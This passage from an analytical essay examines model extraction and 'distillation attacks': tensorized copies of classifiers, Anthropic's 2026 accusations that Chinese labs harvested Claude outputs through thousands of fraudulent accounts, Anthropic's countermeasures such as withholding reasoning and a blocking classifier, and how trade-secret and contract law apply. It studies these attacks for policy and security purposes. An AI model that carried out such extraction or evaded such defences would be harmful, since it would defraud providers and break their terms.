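Remark 4.1 rests entirely on user-level access, which every customer has. Someone sorting recordings for a call centre and someone building a tensor train both send inputs and get labels back. This makes extraction harder to judge than a break-in, where the access itself is wrong. The copier in the voice experiment also had recordings from the same pool of speakers as the training data, whereas a stranger would have to find equally suitable ones.

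In the taxonomy of Oliynyk and colleagues, the copier gets approximate behaviour and none of the network's weights. Whether that behaviour is the network's depends on which of the aims stated by Pareja Monturiol and colleagues one considers. If the aim is a new approximation of the distribution behind the data, the network works like a labelling service, and the copier is learning about voices. If the aim is to preserve the form of the network's own approximation, the work is much closer to copying.

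Neither definition sets a minimum for how well the copy must match. Before any further training, the tensorized voice classifiers had between 63% and 78% of the original networks' advantage over guessing. That is enough to call them working classifiers, but it only weakly supports the word "reconstruct", because nobody measured their fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues would still classify such a copy as theft, because their category of theft requires only task accuracy.

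The remark leaves out permission altogether. It makes a large difference in these four cases:

| Case | Does the copy reproduce the function? | Does the owner lose by it? | Did the owner agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A provider tensorizes its own voice classifier, using only labels | Yes | No | Yes, because the copier is the owner |
| A customer tensorizes a paid service against its terms and sells predictions from the copy | Yes | Yes, in lost sales | No |
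| A researcher tensorizes a service at the owner's invitation | Yes | Perhaps, if the findings put customers off | Yes |
| A customer breaks the terms, but the copy is no better than guessing | No | Hardly, since the customer paid for the queries | No |

Only the customer who resells predictions is stealing by every standard. The invited researcher also fully meets Tramèr and colleagues' definition. The customer with the useless copy has broken a promise but obtained nothing. A copy can be useless, since a few tensor trains in the follow-up on clinical models did no better than chance.

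Security engineers have good reason to ignore permission, because they want to know what a stranger with an account could do. The invited researcher's success is the best evidence they can get. Remark 4.1 is correct as a claim about security, since owners should expect tensorization from users. Whether a particular user did wrong depends on what they had agreed to, whether they lied to get access, and how their actions affected the owner.

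One argument that copying is wrong even when it breaks no agreement is that the copier free-rides on the owner's investment. The owner paid for data, experts and computing, and the copier gets much of the result for the price of the queries. But the owner still has the model, and selling answers gradually discloses what the model does. The strength of the free-rider argument depends on how much the copier saved. Shafran and colleagues found that copiers with suitable data saved little beyond the cost of labels. Someone who used ten million queries to copy a small voice classifier would have saved nothing, since anyone can train a better one on public recordings.

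### The accusations of February 2026

The same argument over language models has reached governments. A language model's answer can contain pages of code or reasoning, far more than a classifier's label, and another developer can train a model directly on it. Companies that sell these models call such copying "distillation", or a "distillation attack" when they object to it.

In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had circumvented OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting the capabilities of its language model, Claude. Anthropic claimed to have found more than 16 million exchanges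 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic described what each company seemed to want. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot's interests also included data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in training another model. Such a grade is more like a classifier's label than a page of text, because it shows what Claude prefers without giving an answer to imitate.

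In the same post, Anthropic called distillation a widely used and legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models. It objected to competitors using the method to acquire capabilities they would otherwise have had to develop. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused them of violating "corporate law", but the rules Anthropic named were its own terms of service and its regional restrictions, under which it does not offer Claude commercially in China.

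Anthropic also acknowledged that a typical request in these campaigns could look harmless on its own. The 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic's case depends on the total, the repetition, and who was behind the accounts. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with corroboration from others in the industry. The post contains no logs that would let an outsider check this. When TechInformed published its report, none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered press requests.

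### Alibaba, Moonshot and the White House

In June, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, made a larger accusation in a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, she blamed operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba and its Qwen AI laboratory for 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. She called the effect of such campaigns "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" and asked Congress to tighten export controls on chips and penalize developers caught distilling.

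Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, and Anthropic had said so itself in February, but it doesn't address the claim about fraudulent accounts. Using a common technique on another company's model can still breach a contract.

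The two newspapers also differ about what the letter alleged. The Free Press Journal says the campaign was designed to give Qwen capabilities from Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. The Global Times, relying on Reuters, attributes to Anthropic the more cautious claim that distillation helps China reach that model's level sooner. This second claim could be true even if no one at Alibaba queried Mythos Preview.

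In April, the US government issued a memorandum about foreign efforts to harvest the outputs of American models. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed to have information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He did not say what the consequences might be. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions and said that US authorities were finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones.

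A watermark that survived training would be good evidence that a model had learned from another model's outputs. It wouldn't show who collected those outputs or on what terms, because such text also circulates on the public internet. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reported that some industry experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launches were so close together. Moonshot had not responded publicly by 23 July. China's government had rejected similar accusations before and credited the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation.

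Kratsios drew the same line as Anthropic, accepting distillation in general but objecting when it is large-scale, covert and intended "to steal American IP". Bessent said more sharply that "open source is not open season on American IP." Both statements assume that what the companies took was property. According to Hamit, the government would consider sanctions and a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* includes a sceptical comment from its technology editor, who argued that nobody can stop software at the border and that companies should harden their defences instead.

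Anthropic published its next set of figures in September. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) adds that Anthropic now accused seven laboratories in China, including Xiaomi, and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. All the figures below are Anthropic's own.

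| Published in 2026 | Company accused | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Not given separately | Not given |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Not given |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | Not given separately | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
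| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | May to July |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so they shouldn't be added. At the peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, the 3,500 accounts would have averaged about 850 each, far more than one person could type.

In September, Anthropic made a different kind of accusation against Moonshot and DeepSeek, alleging that they had passed live customer conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and used its replies as training data. If so, the companies also wronged their customers, who presumably thought they were talking to a Chinese model.

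These figures show how much text the accused companies may have received, not how much they copied, since a developer can collect text without learning much from it. In the research on classifiers, for example, Jagielski and colleagues' copy of the Instagram model agreed with it only slightly more often than a network that had never queried it. Only Moonshot could run the equivalent test for Kimi K3, which would be to train it again without any of Claude's answers and compare the results. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions.

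That question matters more for policy than for blame. If a company lied to open thousands of accounts, it did so whether or not the data was useful. But Anthropic argues for export controls on the grounds that Chinese models owe their quality to American ones. That claim requires evidence about the models, and so far the companies and the government have mostly published evidence about the traffic.

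### Anthropic's defences, October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) defined a distillation attack as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract one model's capabilities and replicate them in another without the original developer's authorization. This differs from both academic definitions. Lack of authorization is a central condition, which the definition by Tramèr and colleagues omits. The attack must also be covert and large in scale, so the definition would not cover a lone customer who openly copied a small model, even though the customer would have breached the contract.

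The post reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. A 90% reduction leaves ten times as much data as a 99% one. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the measure was the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which are the pieces of text in which Claude works through a problem before it responds. Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning from distillers while still giving customers the answer. This resembles the oldest defence in this literature, which is to return a label and withhold the scores.

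According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company combined controls on how reasoning data moves between accounts with a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. It also penalised persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic put the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1% per request and one request in 1,000 were an extraction attempt, a classifier that caught every attempt would block about one honest request for each dishonest one. The reduction of 90% to 99% is also Anthropic's own estimate, and it can't include distillers the company hasn't noticed.

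The Tribune reports that Anthropic had turned away significant revenue, and trillions of tokens of traffic, by blocking these networks. The distillers were therefore bringing in money, and the harm Anthropic complained of came from what they could do with the answers. One of the company's two reasons for concern was safety. It argued that developers had released distilled models without proportionate safeguards, and it cited GLM-5.3, for which it said the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. The safety argument has some weight, because cheaper copying lets more companies reach dangerous capabilities. But an equally capable model that Zhipu had built without querying anyone would be just as dangerous, so the argument supports restricting such models but doesn't support the charge of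 theft.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main US federal law on trade secrets, covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of a model on a company's own servers easily fit this description, but the model's answers fit it badly because the company sells them.

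The Act lets an owner sue someone who acquired a secret by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. It excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by testing it, and Lowd and Meek used the term for their attack.

The cryptographic attacks recover the secret itself, the weights, but a customer with an honest account could argue that this was lawful reverse engineering. Tensorization and training on answers produce copies that don't contain the original weights, so the owner would first have to persuade a court that the model's function as a whole was a secret. The allegations against the Chinese companies make a stronger case for improper means, because opening accounts under false identities looks like misrepresentation.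 Anthropic would still need to identify the secret those companies acquired, and the reasoning it withholds from users is a better candidate than the answers it delivers.

*Compulife Software v. Newman*, decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in 2020, shows how the amount taken could matter. Compulife kept a secret database of life-insurance premiums and let the public request free quotes from it on a website. Competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes from the site. The court held that taking enough quotes could amount to taking a protected part of the database, even though each quote was public. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated the secret. Anthropic's argument about patterns of traffic is very similar, but the analogy is imperfect because each quote was an entry in Compulife's database, while a neural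 network's answers are not its weights.

In the European Union, the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 treats acquisition as lawful when it results from "observation, study, disassembly or testing of a product or object". The product must be available to the public or lawfully in the possession of someone who has no valid legal duty to limit what they acquire from it. On one reading, the condition about legal duty applies only to a product in someone's possession, so anyone could test a model that the public can use, whatever its terms of service. But the directive's preamble describes reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", and adds that the law may limit such agreements. A service that runs on someone else's computer also may not be a "product or object" at all. The directive separately prohibits unauthorised access to files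 that contain a secret, as well as any other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices, which might well include using false accounts.

### Contract terms

Because trade-secret law is so uncertain, much depends on what the customer agreed to. OpenAI's terms of use, in the version effective December 2024, give customers ownership of the output but forbid using it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. They also forbid attempts to discover the underlying components of its services, except where the law overrides that ban.

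A term like this would settle most of the tensorization cases without any definition of stealing. The customer with the useless copy has broken it just as the reseller has, although the owner could prove little loss. The invited researcher has a separate agreement, and the provider needs no agreement. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and someone who trains on a model's answers found on a public website has usually made no agreement with the developer.

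In the United States, copyright gives the developer little help against such a person. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that copyright requires a human author, so nobody owns the copyright in a model's unaided output. Copyright law can even make the developer's terms harder to enforce. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed the social network's claims over the copying of public posts, because enforcing its terms would have given it a private version of copyright over material that belonged to its users or to nobody. A developer who sued over copied outputs would probably face the same defence.

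The long dispute between SAS Institute and World Programming is closer to model extraction, although it involved no machine learning. SAS sold statistical software, and World Programming wanted to sell a program that ran the same scripts and gave the same results. World Programming bought copies of a SAS learning edition, studied how the software responded, and wrote its own code to match. The SAS licence restricted that edition to non-commercial use and prohibited reverse engineering. In extraction terms, World Programming aimed for fidelity, had user-level access and never saw the source code.

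The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2012 that copyright does not protect what a program does, and that someone with a licensed copy may study how it works to learn the ideas behind it, even if the licence forbids this. The English courts then rejected SAS's main claims against World Programming. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled in 2017 that the same conduct had breached the licence. It also upheld a jury's finding that World Programming had fraudulently obtained the licence by accepting terms it did not mean to keep, and left in place an award of about $79 million.

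Someone who queries a remote model never receives a copy of the program, so the European ruling may not protect them. An American court might apply the Fourth Circuit's reasoning to a company that opened accounts under terms it planned to break, but the winner might not be able to collect damages. The English High Court refused in 2018 to enforce the American award to SAS, and a judgment against a company in China could also go unenforced.
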